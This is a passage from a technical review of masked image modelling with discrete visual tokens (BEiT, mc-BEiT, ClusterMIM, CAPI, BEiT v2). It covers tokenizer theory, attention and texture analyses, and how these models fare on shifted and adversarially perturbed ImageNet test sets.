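Peng and colleagues also grouped image patches by token. The patches for one token, number 7856, included the eyes of people, cats, dogs, fish and snakes. They write that the tokens do not depend on colour, lighting, rotation or scale, which might make a model robust. But their evidence for this is a set of example pictures, some of which show mistakes, such as a spot on a fish's body that received the token for eyes.

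### Targets with more than one right answer

Li and colleagues thought any single token was too strict a target. Even with VQGAN's tokenizer, they found a patch of a dog and a patch of a shoe with the same token, while similar patches of grass had different ones. Their method, mc-BEiT (for "multi-choice"), keeps the tokenizer but uses its scores for all 8,192 tokens. It converts the scores to probabilities using a softmax with a temperature of 4, so a token with a score of 10 gets only 1.65 times the weight of a token with a score of 8. The transformer is trained to match this whole distribution, after it has been blended with those of other patches in the same image. The final target is 0.8 p + 0.2 W p, where p holds the distributions of all patches and W weights them by how similar their features are in the transformer being trained.

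After 800 epochs, soft targets raised accuracy from 83.2% to 83.7% with DALL-E's tokenizer and from 83.8% to 84.1% with VQGAN's. The shared answers (W p) were insufficient as the only target, giving 81.8% accuracy after 100 epochs, because the similarities are unreliable early in training.

A soft target changes slightly when the tokenizer's scores do, so it retains some of the fine variation lost by choosing one token. In mc-BEiT, that variation improved ordinary accuracy by half a point. If discreteness protects a model against small pixel changes, soft targets may have reduced that protection.

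### A theory of what tokens do

Du, Wang and Wang (2024), in *On the Role of Discrete Tokenization in Visual Representation Learning*, offer an explanation of why some tokens work better than others. In their account, masked prediction links two images when their visible parts must lead to the same prediction, because training then pushes the network to represent those parts alike.

When the target is raw pixels, such links are scarce, because two photographs almost never hide exactly the same content. Tokens create more of them. Write x₁ for a visible part, x₂ for a hidden part and t(x₂) for its tokens. Du and colleagues call two hidden parts equivalent when t(x₂) = t(x₂′), and the equivalent parts form a class S. The strength of the link between two visible parts is the average, over all classes S, of

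M(x₁ | S) · M(x₁′ | S)

where M(x₁ | S) is the probability that x₁ is the visible part given that the hidden part belongs to S. If the hidden ears of two dogs share a token, the visible remains of the two photographs become linked, which helps a later classifier. If a dog's ear shares a token with the toe of a shoe, the link does harm.

Earlier work on MAE supplies a bound on the classification error that remains after pretraining:

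error ≤ c₁ Σ λ_i² + c₂ α

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the normalised matrix of links, and the sum of their squares is large when the visible parts fall into many groups with few links between the groups. α is the probability that two linked parts belong to different classes. A good tokenizer must therefore create many links, but few between parts of different classes.

Du and colleagues work this out for a toy model. There are two classes of n patches each, and m patches belong to both, so the overlap is t = m/n. To draw an example, pick a class at random, then pick a visible patch and a hidden patch from it. They set c₂ to 5/2 times c₁ and write c for c₁. Keeping only the leading terms, the bounds are:

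| Tokens | Bound | At t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (every hidden patch is its own target) | c(2 − 15t/4) | 1.625c |
| One token per class | c(2 − 9t/2) | 1.55c |
| Tokens that mix the classes evenly | c(7/2 − 27t/4) | 2.825c |

Mixed tokens have by far the worst bound. The figure of 2.825c appears to be a mistake, since the preceding line of the derivation gives c(9/4 − 17t/4), or 1.825c. Using 1.825c doesn't change the order of the three.

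The advantage of class-aligned tokens over no tokens is more delicate because it depends on the weight given to α. At t = 0.1, the tokens lower the sum of squared eigenvalues from about 1.5 to 1.3 but double α from about 0.05 to 0.1. The net effect is favorable with a weight of 5/2 on α, but would be unfavorable with a weight above 4. Du and colleagues describe class-aligned tokens as strengthening links within a class and weakening links between classes, but in their formulas the weight of a link within a class falls from 0.475/n² without tokens to 0.4525/n² with them. In the toy model, every visible patch already occurs with every hidden patch of its class, so tokens can't add any missing links. Real photographs do lack such links, so the argument is more plausible for them than for the toy model.

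Du and colleagues also prove that the tokenizer that minimises the bound is the label function, which gives every hidden part the label of its class. The proof assumes that a visible part and a hidden part can occur together only if they have the same class label. Real images break this assumption, since the same hidden patch of grass can appear in images of cows, horses or footballs.

The bound concerns ordinary accuracy, on images from the same source as the training data. It has no term for distribution shift or adversarial perturbations. A tokenizer that returned labels would turn pretraining into supervised classification of masked images, and Ilyas and colleagues found that supervised classifiers use non-robust features. The ideal tokenizer under this theorem could therefore be a poor one for robustness. In PeCo, Dong and colleagues tried something close to this tokenizer by training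 the codebook vectors to predict class labels, but even ordinary accuracy stayed at 82.9%.

### Testing the theory with k-means

The theory suggests measuring how well tokens line up with classes. For each token i, Du and colleagues count the classes of the images in which it occurs and turn the counts into a normalised vector R(i). For a codebook of l entries their metric, token-class alignment similarity (TCAS), is

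(1/l) Σ_i (1 − ‖R(i)‖)² + (1/l²) Σ_{i≠j} (R(i) · R(j))²

Despite the name, lower is better. The score falls when each token concentrates on one class and different tokens concentrate on different classes.

They also built a very simple tokenizer, ClusterMIM. It runs k-means, a standard procedure that sorts vectors into K groups around K centres, on image patches. A patch's token is the number of its nearest centre. One version clusters raw pixels and another clusters the features of a trained network. The following results come from Small models that Du and colleagues pretrained for 200 epochs on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes:

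| Target | TCAS | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels (MAE) | – | 45.9% | 81.8% |
| DALL-E-type tokenizer | 0.86 | 41.2% | 80.2% |
| VQGAN | 0.77 | 44.3% | 80.9% |
| Perceptual tokenizer (PeCo) | 0.69 | 53.2% | 83.6% |
| k-means on pixels, K = 50 | 0.56 | 52.7% | 86.4% |
| k-means on DINO features, K = 100 | 0.15 | 59.7% | 84.7% |
| k-means on features of a supervised ViT, K = 100 | 0.09 | 64.8% | 83.1% |

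Across the 16 tokenizers that Du and colleagues tried, alignment with classes has a correlation of 0.85 with linear-probe accuracy but only about 0.5 with fine-tuned accuracy. Tokens from the supervised ViT were the closest to the class labels, yet their fine-tuned accuracy was more than three points below that of clusters of raw pixels.

The 86.4% for pixel clusters is striking because a choice among 50 clusters carries less than 6 bits, compared with 13 for a DALL-E token. But accuracy was 84.6% with 25 clusters, 86.4% with 50, 83.7% with 100 and 84.8% with 200, and this uneven pattern suggests that the best figure is partly luck. On the full ImageNet, with a Base model, pixel clusters reached 83.2% and MAE 82.9%. After longer training both reached 83.6%, though ClusterMIM needed half as many epochs. Predicting clusters of DINO features gave 83.8% and predicting the features directly gave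 83.7%, so turning features into tokens again made almost no difference after fine-tuning.

### A vocabulary of random vectors

If the content of the tokens were crucial, pretraining with a meaningless vocabulary should work badly. El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021) tested such a vocabulary in *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?* They represented each patch by its raw pixels and assigned it the token whose vocabulary vector had the highest cosine similarity to those pixels. All their vocabularies had 8,192 entries. They pretrained models on ImageNet with BEiT's method, then fine-tuned them on iNaturalist 2019, a set of photographs of 1,010 kinds of plants and animals.

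| Vocabulary | Accuracy on iNaturalist 2019 |
|---|---|
| DALL-E tokenizer | 75.2% |
| Random vectors | 75.2% |
| Random patches from the training images | 75.3% |
| k-means centres of patches | 75.0% |

Random vectors did as well as DALL-E's trained tokenizer, and they made pretraining 26% faster. The test set has only 3,003 images, so a difference of a point or so could go undetected. But El-Nouby and colleagues also used random vectors in their own method, SplitMask. It divides the patches into two halves, predicts the tokens of each half from the other, and trains the model to produce similar summaries of the image from both. SplitMask reached 83.6% on ImageNet after 300 epochs, while BEiT with DALL-E's tokens reached 82.8%. The additions to the method probably account for the gain, but using random vectors evidently did not prevent it.

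This fits the PeCo result better than it first appears to, because the four vocabularies all group patches by their pixels, and PeCo without its perceptual loss also matched DALL-E's tokens. Dong et al. and Peng et al. got larger gains when they used features from MoCo v3, DINO or CLIP. The main exception is Du et al.'s pixel clusters on ImageNet-100, but their advantage mostly disappears on the full dataset.

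The random vocabulary is a useful comparison for robustness because its tokens are as discrete as DALL-E's but contain no learned knowledge. A robustness gain with random tokens would suggest that discreteness is the cause, while a gain only with CLIP's tokens would suggest that the teacher is. El-Nouby and colleagues did not make this comparison on attacked images.

### Clusters that change during training

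The methods above fix the vocabulary before pretraining starts. Another line of work learns the vocabulary along with the model. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (Darcet, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2025) traces this work from DeepCluster, which used k-means clusters as substitute labels for images, through SwAV and DINO to iBOT, which applied DINO's loss to masked patches. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also use iBOT's loss (*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, 2026), so some of the leading general-purpose vision models still train with a form of token prediction.

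iBOT's clusters are implicit in the output layer of the network, and its training is unstable without DINO's loss on whole images. Darcet and colleagues made the clusters explicit in a method called CAPI:

1. The teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's, processes the whole image and produces 196 vectors.
2. A learned matrix scores each vector against 16,384 cluster centres, which gives the patch a probability for every cluster.
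3. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm adjusts these probabilities until all clusters receive about equal use. This guards against empty clusters, much as Peng and colleagues guard against codebook collapse.
4. The student processes 69 of the patches, and a separate predictor estimates the cluster probabilities of some of the hidden ones.

The student is given the position of every masked patch, so if the clusters come to encode position, it can predict them without using the image's content. Darcet and colleagues prevent this by balancing the clusters separately at each of the 196 positions, so that a patch's position carries no information about its cluster.

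With a small attention layer and a linear classifier on top of the frozen features, predicting clusters gave 81.4% on ImageNet, and regressing the teacher's features directly gave 79.3%. Training with iBOT's loss in the same set-up failed, reaching only 11.1%. Discrete targets therefore helped by about two points in this frozen-feature test. Increasing the number of clusters from 1,024 to 32,768 also improved accuracy, from 73.8% to 81.7%. Du and colleagues found no such trend with k-means. Their best linear-probe results came with 50 clusters of pixels and 100 clusters of DINO features, rather than 1,000. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to tell why the results disagree.

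After longer training on ImageNet-22k, a set of 14 million images, CAPI's Large model reached 83.6% in this test, compared with 40.8% for BEiT's Large model pretrained on the same images. This gap is much wider than any difference between tokenizers after fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning makes up for much of what a model fails to learn from poor targets.

Researchers were still adopting such targets in late 2026. *MaskedVGGT* (2026) applies CAPI's balanced clusters to several views of the same scene so that the student learns about three-dimensional structure. The student receives some views complete and the others heavily masked, and predicts the clusters of the hidden patches.

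Features can retain a patch's appearance even when the training target leaves it out. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how much of a patch's appearance can be recovered from frozen features when iBOT's patch targets are added to training. The amount stayed about the same or rose slightly in smaller models, and fell only in the deeper layers of larger models.

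## What kind of features does token prediction produce?

Before fine-tuning, BEiT can pick out objects and match their parts nearly as well as some networks trained in other ways. It is much worse at grouping images by class, and a linear probe on its features reaches only 56.7% on ImageNet. Models that predict pixels have similar strengths and weaknesses. Bao and colleagues intended BEiT to depend less on fine detail than those models do, but it is harder to tell whether it does, because the most direct tests on pretrained features used models that predict pixels.

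### How far attention reaches

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared masked image modelling with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image and different vectors to different images. Most of the tests used two Base-size ViTs pretrained on ImageNet without labels, one with SimMIM, which predicts pixels, and one with MoCo v3, a contrastive method.

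They first measured how far each patch looks. The attention distance of patch i is

d_i = Σ_j a_ij · ‖p_i − p_j‖

where a_ij is the share of its attention that goes to patch j, and p_i and p_j are the positions of the two patches. A patch that divides its attention equally between itself and a neighbour 16 pixels away has a distance of 8 pixels. If every patch spread its attention evenly over a 224 by 224 image, the average would be about 117 pixels.

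Their second measure captures whether different patches attend to different things. Pick a patch q at random and let k be a patch drawn according to q's attention. The normalised mutual information is

I(q; k) / √(H(q) · H(k))

where I is the information that q and k carry about each other and H is entropy. The value is 1 if every patch attends only to itself and 0 if all patches have the same attention map.

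In the later layers, MoCo v3 had much longer attention distances than SimMIM and much lower mutual information. All its patches had nearly the same attention map, which usually traced the main object. SimMIM's patches each had their own map and attended to nearby and similar patches. Park and colleagues argue that a shared map of the object helps a linear probe tell images apart but erases differences between patches that fine-tuning could use. When they restricted MoCo's attention to a small neighbourhood, linear-probe accuracy fell and fine-tuned accuracy rose, as expected under this explanation.

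Park and colleagues also applied both attention measures to BEiT, MAE and DINO. BEiT and MAE gave results similar to SimMIM's, while DINO's were similar to MoCo v3's. Attention therefore seems to depend less on whether a network predicts tokens or pixels than on whether it fills in patches or compares whole images.

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) found the same division among six Base-size ViTs, including a BEiT that had not been fine-tuned. Each layer of these models has 12 heads, which compute attention in parallel. In the last layers, every head in the supervised model, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3 attended over long distances, while BEiT and MAE still had a mixture of local and long-range heads. This mixture makes sense for networks that must reconstruct every region of an image, including the background.

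BEiT and MAE differ in their last layers. Walmer and colleagues found that the patch features from MAE's final layer resembled those of DINO and MoCo v3 more than BEiT's did. BEiT's features were most useful for other tasks around layers 8 and 9 of 12. They attribute this to BEiT's lack of a separate decoder, which leaves its last layers to do the decoding. The tokens are probably not responsible, since Park and colleagues found that linear-probe accuracy also declines in the last layers of SimMIM, which predicts pixels and has no separate decoder.

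### Objects in the attention maps

To see whether BEiT's attention separates objects, Bao and colleagues chose patches in photographs from COCO, a dataset not used in BEiT's pretraining, and plotted each patch's attention in the last layer. The evidence is a small set of pictures, in which a patch on one object attends mostly to other parts of the same object. Bao and colleagues suggest that this ability to separate objects, learned without labels, could help fine-tuned models generalise, especially when labelled images are few.

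Walmer and colleagues measured this. For each head, they kept the patches that received the top 60% of the attention from the summary vector, the extra vector that belongs to no patch. They scored how well this region matched a hand-drawn outline of the object by dividing the area of overlap by the combined area. When they took the best head in each layer, BEiT, MAE and MoCo v3 scored close to DINO, which is known for this ability. The scores levelled off as early as layers 3 to 6.

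In BEiT's final layer, however, the attention maps that Walmer and colleagues display match the objects poorly. These maps show attention from the summary vector in the layer's first head, whereas the maps from Bao and colleagues, which seem to conflict with them, show attention from a chosen patch. BEiT's pretraining has no loss on the summary vector, so that vector's attention may be uninformative even where the patches' attention follows objects.

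Neither result is closely related to robustness. An attention map shows where a network gathers information, but even if the map outlines an object perfectly, the network could still rely on easily disrupted texture inside the outline.

### Frequency, texture and shape

Park and colleagues tested more directly whether the models rely on fine detail. They treated the 14 by 14 grid of patch vectors at each layer as a small image, split it into waves of different frequencies, and compared the strength of the highest-frequency and lowest-frequency waves. They found relatively stronger high frequencies in SimMIM than in MoCo v3 and concluded that masked modelling exploits fine texture.

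That conclusion needs some care because the measure captures how much neighbouring patch vectors differ, not sensitivity to differences between neighbouring pixels. Patches are 16 pixels apart, so the shortest wave this grid can represent repeats every 32 pixels.

They added random noise to the pixels of ImageNet photographs, one narrow frequency band at a time, and measured the loss of accuracy. High-frequency noise reduced SimMIM's accuracy considerably more than MoCo v3's.

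They also tested whether the models classify by texture or by shape. The usual test of this kind uses images in which the two disagree, such as the outline of a cat filled with the texture of elephant skin. Shape bias is then

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a model answers "cat" or another correct shape on 40 of 100 such images, names the texture on 35 and gives some other answer on 25, its shape bias is 40/75, or 53%. The measure ignores the 25 other answers. A model with 20 shape answers and 5 texture answers would have a shape bias of 80% even though it recognised half as many shapes. A high shape bias therefore does not guarantee accuracy on unfamiliar images. (Mao and colleagues applied this measure to transformers that take visual tokens as input.)

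Park and colleagues trained linear probes on the frozen models and tested them on Stylized ImageNet, a set of images with altered textures. Compared with a supervised ViT, MoCo v3 relied more on shape and SimMIM relied more on texture. After fine-tuning on labelled images, the two models still differed in the same direction on both the noise and texture tests, but by much less.

The pretraining objective may not explain the whole difference. According to Walmer and colleagues, MoCo v3 trains on altered copies of each image, including blurred and greyscale ones. Matching a sharp copy to a blurred one directly rewards a network for ignoring high frequencies. BEiT's pretraining varies the crop, orientation and colours of its images but does not blur them.

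Park and colleagues report no frequency or texture results for BEiT. Its attention resembles SimMIM's, so it plausibly relies on texture too, but a model can attend locally without attending to fine detail. For example, a network could compare only the average colours of adjacent patches and still have a short attention distance. Running the noise test on two MAE models, one trained to predict tokens and the other to predict pixels, could show what difference tokens make.

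### Linear separability

Peng and colleagues collected linear-probe results for Base-size models on ImageNet:

| Model | Pretraining task | Epochs listed | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | Predict DALL-E's tokens | 300 | 56.7% |
| MAE | Predict pixels | 1,600 | 67.8% |
| MoCo v3 | Match altered copies of an image | 300 | 76.7% |
| BEiT v2 | Predict tokens based on CLIP's features | 300 | 80.1% |

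It is uncertain whether BEiT trained for 300 or 800 epochs. Bao and colleagues had already published the 56.7% figure, and their standard run lasted 800. MAE trained at least twice as long in either case, so its 11-point lead does not show that pixels are the better target. A poor choice of layer does not explain BEiT's low score, because Bao and colleagues took it from layer 9, where the probe did best.

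BEiT v2 also predicts tokens, and it has the highest score in the table. Part of that score comes from an additional loss that trains its summary vector, but the model still reached 77.9% without this loss. Predicting tokens therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning features that separate classes. The content of the tokens matters a great deal, and in BEiT v2 it comes from CLIP. Model size matters too. BEiT's Large model scored 73.5%, about four points behind MoCo v3's Large model, whereas the Base models are 20 points apart.

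Walmer and colleagues used a stricter test with no trained classifier, giving each image the most common label among the 20 training images with the nearest summary vectors. BEiT reached 26.8% at its best layer, MAE 45.2% and MoCo v3 71.6%. BEiT moved ahead of MAE when the task was to match the same point on two objects of one kind, such as the left ear of two different cats. BEiT found 24.1% of the points, MAE 22.7% and MoCo v3 25.9%. BEiT's patch features evidently hold useful information about parts, but its pretraining never required it to combine that information into a description of the whole image. Bao and colleagues explain the low linear-probe score in much the same way, and they note that fine-tuning closes the gap. BEiT and MoCo v3 both reach 83.2% after fine-tuning.

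A low linear-probe score doesn't imply poor robustness either. Write h(x) for the frozen features of image x. The probe gives the correct class y a lead over a rival class k of

m_k = (w_y − w_k) · h(x) + b_y − b_k

where w and b are the probe's weights and offsets. The probe classifies the image correctly if this lead is positive for every rival. A pixel change δ cannot alter the answer as long as, for every rival,

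‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ < m_k / ‖w_y − w_k‖

A linear probe's accuracy depends only on whether the correct class scores higher than the others, but its robustness also depends on the size of that lead and on how far a small pixel change can move the features. Ordinary linear probing does not measure this movement. Suppose a probe classifies 77 of 100 images correctly, each with just enough lead to withstand a feature movement of 1. If an attacker can move the features by 2 in any direction, the probe's robust accuracy is zero. If a second probe classifies only 57 of the images correctly with the same lead, but the attacker can move its features by only 0.5, its robust accuracy is 57%.

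Fine-tuning changes both the features and the classifier, so probe results are a poor guide even to the fine-tuned model's ordinary accuracy, as the comparison of BEiT v2's tokenizers showed.

### Blur, occlusion and noise

In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) measured how much damaging an image changes its features in a fine-tuned Base-size MAE. They used 50 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. For each image, they averaged the patch vectors of the clean and damaged versions separately, then computed the cosine similarity between the two averages.

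They damaged the images in two ways. One was Gaussian blur, which at its strongest replaced each pixel with a weighted average over an 11 by 11 neighbourhood. The other was hiding the patches that contributed most to the model's prediction, as estimated from its attention.

| Damage | Accuracy | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest blur | 89.8% | 0.97 |
| Strongest blur | 80.8% | 0.79 |
| 90% of patches hidden, most attended first | 60.8% | 0.67 |

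Under the strongest blur, the similarity averaged about 0.92 for images the model still classified correctly and 0.29 for those it got wrong. The moderate overall average therefore combines images whose features hardly changed with images whose features changed almost completely.

Shrivastava and colleagues link MAE's tolerance to long-range attention, which they found in every layer, with average distances of 80 to 120 pixels. Evenly spread attention would produce an average distance at the upper end of that range. The finding also conflicts with the local heads that Walmer and colleagues found in MAE's later layers and with the short attention distances that Park and colleagues measured, so this explanation is doubtful. The accuracy figures don't depend on it, but no other model went through the same blur and occlusion tests for comparison.

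BEiT was not tested. A reasonable guess is that it would tolerate some occlusion, since it also learned from images with missing patches, though its pretraining hid far less of each image. The blur result casts some doubt on BEiT's premise. MAE was pretrained to reproduce pixels, yet its fine-tuned version lost only nine points between the mildest and the strongest blur. Predicting pixels evidently does not leave a classifier dependent on the finest detail, so tokens may not be needed to avoid that dependence.

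Blur only removes detail, whereas noise and adversarial perturbations replace it with misleading detail. A network that copes without fine detail can still misclassify images in which that detail is wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues found that noise reduced MAE's accuracy more than many other kinds of corruption did, which is consistent with SimMIM's weakness against high-frequency noise.

### Fragile patterns under different training objectives

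BEiT's premise implies that a pixel-predicting model should learn readily from fragile fine detail. Li and colleagues trained such a model on the non-robust features of a supervised classifier, and it did not learn readily from them. But masked models also have fragile patterns of their own. Li and colleagues computed faint patterns from which an MAE could reconstruct a clean photograph even after masking. They also used the training objectives of a contrastive model and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, to compute patterns for each. They then trained new networks on only these patterns and tested them with linear probes on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy.

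| Source of the patterns | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive model | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked model (MAE) | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

In each row, the patterns worked best for the method that had produced them. MAE's patterns reached only 22.2% even with MAE, while the contrastive model's patterns reached 60.0% with the contrastive model. Pixel prediction therefore seems to involve some fragile patterns, but not especially useful ones. Li and colleagues didn't test a token-predicting model, so it is unknown whether predicting tokens would weaken these patterns further or replace them with others.

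Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when those networks shared a design. This poor transfer offers little protection to a fine-tuned BEiT, because an attacker can target the finished classifier instead of the pretraining task. When Li and colleagues computed perturbations against a contrastive objective, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. Attacking the label error of a supervised network directly reduced accuracy to 0.8%.

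Another experiment by Li and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that better training signals are enough. They built training images that contained only the robust features of a network already hardened against attack, and trained new networks normally on them. They then tested the new networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps. The supervised networks kept only about 2% to 12% accuracy, depending on which hardened network had supplied the features, and one contrastive network kept 0.2%. These were small networks trained on small images, but the result is discouraging for BEiT, because its tokens change only the prediction target and leave in the input the fragile patterns that Li and colleagues had tried to remove.

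## How do these models score on shifted images?

BEiT v2 beats MAE by 11 to 19 points on three sets of unfamiliar images, but by only about two points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The larger gap is weaker evidence for token prediction than it appears, because most of it is what one would expect from any classifier as accurate as BEiT v2. BEiT v2's tokens also carry knowledge from CLIP, its tokenizer's teacher, and the published comparisons do not separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of predicting tokens.

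### The test sets

Researchers usually measure robustness to distribution shift by fine-tuning a model on ImageNet and then testing it, with no further training, on images of the same classes that differ in some other way. Seven test sets are in common use.

| Test set | Images | What changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test photographs with 15 kinds of computed damage, each at 5 strengths | Noise, blur, weather effects, digital artefacts | New viewpoints, scenes and styles |
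| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs of 200 classes that a ResNet-50 got wrong | Nothing specific | Images that are hard for other models but not for a ResNet-50 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 artworks, cartoons and other renditions of 200 classes | Style, and often shape and perspective | Changes within ordinary photographs |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes | Colour and texture | Changes within ordinary photographs |
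| Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet photographs redrawn by a style-transfer program | Texture, with shapes mostly kept | Changes of shape or viewpoint |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 new photographs, collected to reproduce the original test set | As little as possible | Any large shift |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 photographs with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | Setting and angle | Classes outside the 113 it shares with ImageNet |

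ImageNet-C has its own measure, the mean corruption error (mCE). Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, define it in two steps. For corruption j, let CE_j be a model's error rate, averaged over all images and all five strengths. Then

mCE = (1/15) Σ_j CE_j / CE_j(AlexNet)

where AlexNet is an early convolutional network that serves as the reference. Results usually appear as percentages. If a model gets 40% of foggy images wrong and AlexNet gets 80% wrong, fog contributes 50 to the average. If the model gets 30% of brightened images wrong and AlexNet gets 40% wrong, brightness contributes 75, even though the model made fewer mistakes there. The formula also doesn't subtract the errors a model makes on undamaged images, so a more accurate model tends to have a lower mCE even if damage costs it just as much accuracy.

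ImageNet-A exaggerates differences between models because its creators downloaded labelled photographs from several websites and kept only those that a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, misclassified. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a ResNet-50 scored 0.1% on it. A ResNet-101, only 1.4 points more accurate on ordinary photographs, scored 5.1%, and the best large transformers scored around 60%. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level small gains in ordinary accuracy bring large gains there.

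Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) observe in *CNS-Bench* that the images in ImageNet-R often differ from photographs in shape and perspective as well as style, so it is unclear which change caused a low score. Liu and colleagues do not count ImageNet-V2 as a shift because it is so close to the original, although Taori and colleagues do. Even so, a Base-size MAE scored 83.6% on the original test set and 73.1% on ImageNet-V2.

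A change in training can also raise a model's scores on some test sets and lower them on others. Liu and colleagues compared an ordinary Swin-B with one trained on adversarially perturbed images, a standard defence against attacks. The adversarially trained model did better on ImageNet-R (53.5% against 46.6%) and ImageNet-Sketch (39.3% against 32.4%) but worse on ObjectNet (15.5% against 25.5%) and ImageNet-A (13.1% against 35.8%). They argue that adversarial training makes a model depend more on shape, which helps with drawings but not with unusual viewpoints. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and similarly found that robustness to synthetic changes such as noise often brings little or no robustness to the differences between real collections of photographs.

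### Effective robustness

Suppose model A scores 80% on ordinary test images and 75% on shifted ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B has the higher score on the shifted images, but the shift costs it 14 points and costs A only 5. Taori and colleagues use this example to argue that a fair comparison must take ordinary ("clean") accuracy into account. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

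ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is clean accuracy, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted images, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from a standard model with clean accuracy x. If standard models with 85% clean accuracy typically score 50% on some shifted set, a model with 85% and 54% has an effective robustness of 4 points.

They estimated β from 78 ImageNet models trained without special effort to make them robust. They converted every accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, then fitted a straight line. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and nearly as good for ObjectNet (0.95). Most models that looked robust were simply more accurate.

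Effective robustness can be misleading by itself, because a training method could raise it while lowering accuracy on both standard and shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the difference in shifted accuracy between a model trained with the method and the same model trained without it. In a test on neighbouring video frames, networks trained against adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among the ResNet-50 models, this training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points.

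Training on larger and more varied data was the only measure that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. One trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had 1.1, but another trained on the same collection had −0.23.

### BEiT v2 against MAE

Peng and colleagues tested BEiT v2 and MAE on three of the shifted sets. The clean accuracies below are the best they list for each model after training on ImageNet alone.

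| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, Base | 83.6% | 35.9% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| BEiT v2, Base | 85.5% | 54.4% | 61.0% | 45.6% |
| MAE, Large | 85.9% | 57.1% | 59.9% | 45.3% |
| BEiT v2, Large | 87.3% | 69.0% | 69.9% | 53.5% |

Among the Base models, BEiT v2 leads by 18.5, 12.7 and 11.1 points on the shifted sets and by 1.9 on ImageNet. Among the Large models, it leads by 11.9, 10.0 and 8.2 points on the shifted sets and by 1.4 on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues call these "dramatic gains" and say they demonstrate better generalization.

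The two middle rows suggest that scores on shifted images may depend more on clean accuracy than on the pretraining target. BEiT v2's Base model and MAE's Large model have nearly the same clean accuracy and nearly the same scores on all three shifted sets. MAE's Large model also scores 21 points higher on ImageNet-A than the smaller MAE model, with clean accuracy 2.3 points higher, although both were pretrained to predict pixels.

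A rough way to estimate this, based on Taori and colleagues' method, is to draw a line through the two MAE models on the method's stretched scale and read off the score at a clean accuracy of 85.5%. Liu and colleagues also tested both sizes of MAE, which allows a second estimate.

| BEiT v2, Base | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, from the MAE scores listed by Peng and colleagues | 53.2% | 57.8% | 43.3% |
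| Expected, from the MAE scores of Liu and colleagues | 54.3% | 62.7% | 49.3% |
| Actual | 54.4% | 61.0% | 45.6% |

On the first estimate, BEiT v2 scores 1 to 3 points higher on shifted images than its clean accuracy predicts. On the second, it matches the prediction on ImageNet-A and falls up to 4 points short on the other two sets. The estimates disagree mainly because Liu and colleagues' Large MAE had a clean accuracy of 85.1% instead of 85.9%. A line through two models is a crude baseline, and it assumes that a model's size matters only through its accuracy. Dünkel and colleagues did conclude that larger models did better on shifted images because of their higher clean accuracy, not their size itself. Still, on both estimates, clean accuracy explains most or all of the 11 to 19 points.

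In practice, a Base-size BEiT v2 still classifies more sketches correctly than a Base-size MAE. But the comparison doesn't show that BEiT v2 handles unfamiliar images better than its accuracy on ordinary images would suggest.

Peng and colleagues also do not specify which BEiT v2 checkpoint (saved set of weights) produced the scores. The Base model reached 85.0% after 300 epochs of pretraining and 85.5% after 1,600. If the scores belong to the shorter run, the first estimate of effective robustness rises to between 5 and 6 points. A third version, which reached 86.5%, had an extra round of fine-tuning on the labels of ImageNet-21k (also called ImageNet-22k). Checkpoints with and without this extra round are available to download. According to Hugging Face's *Model card for beitv2_base_patch16_224.in1k_ft_in1k*, that Base model was fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet only. The name of another,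 Hugging Face's *beitv2 base patch16 224.in1k ft in22k in1k*, indicates the extra round. The ImageNet-only checkpoint is the better choice for repeating the comparison with MAE, because MAE did not use ImageNet-21k labels.

### What the CLIP teacher may have contributed

Any effective robustness that remains after accounting for accuracy could come from CLIP rather than from the tokens being discrete. The clean accuracy, which most of the gap depends on, could also come from CLIP instead.

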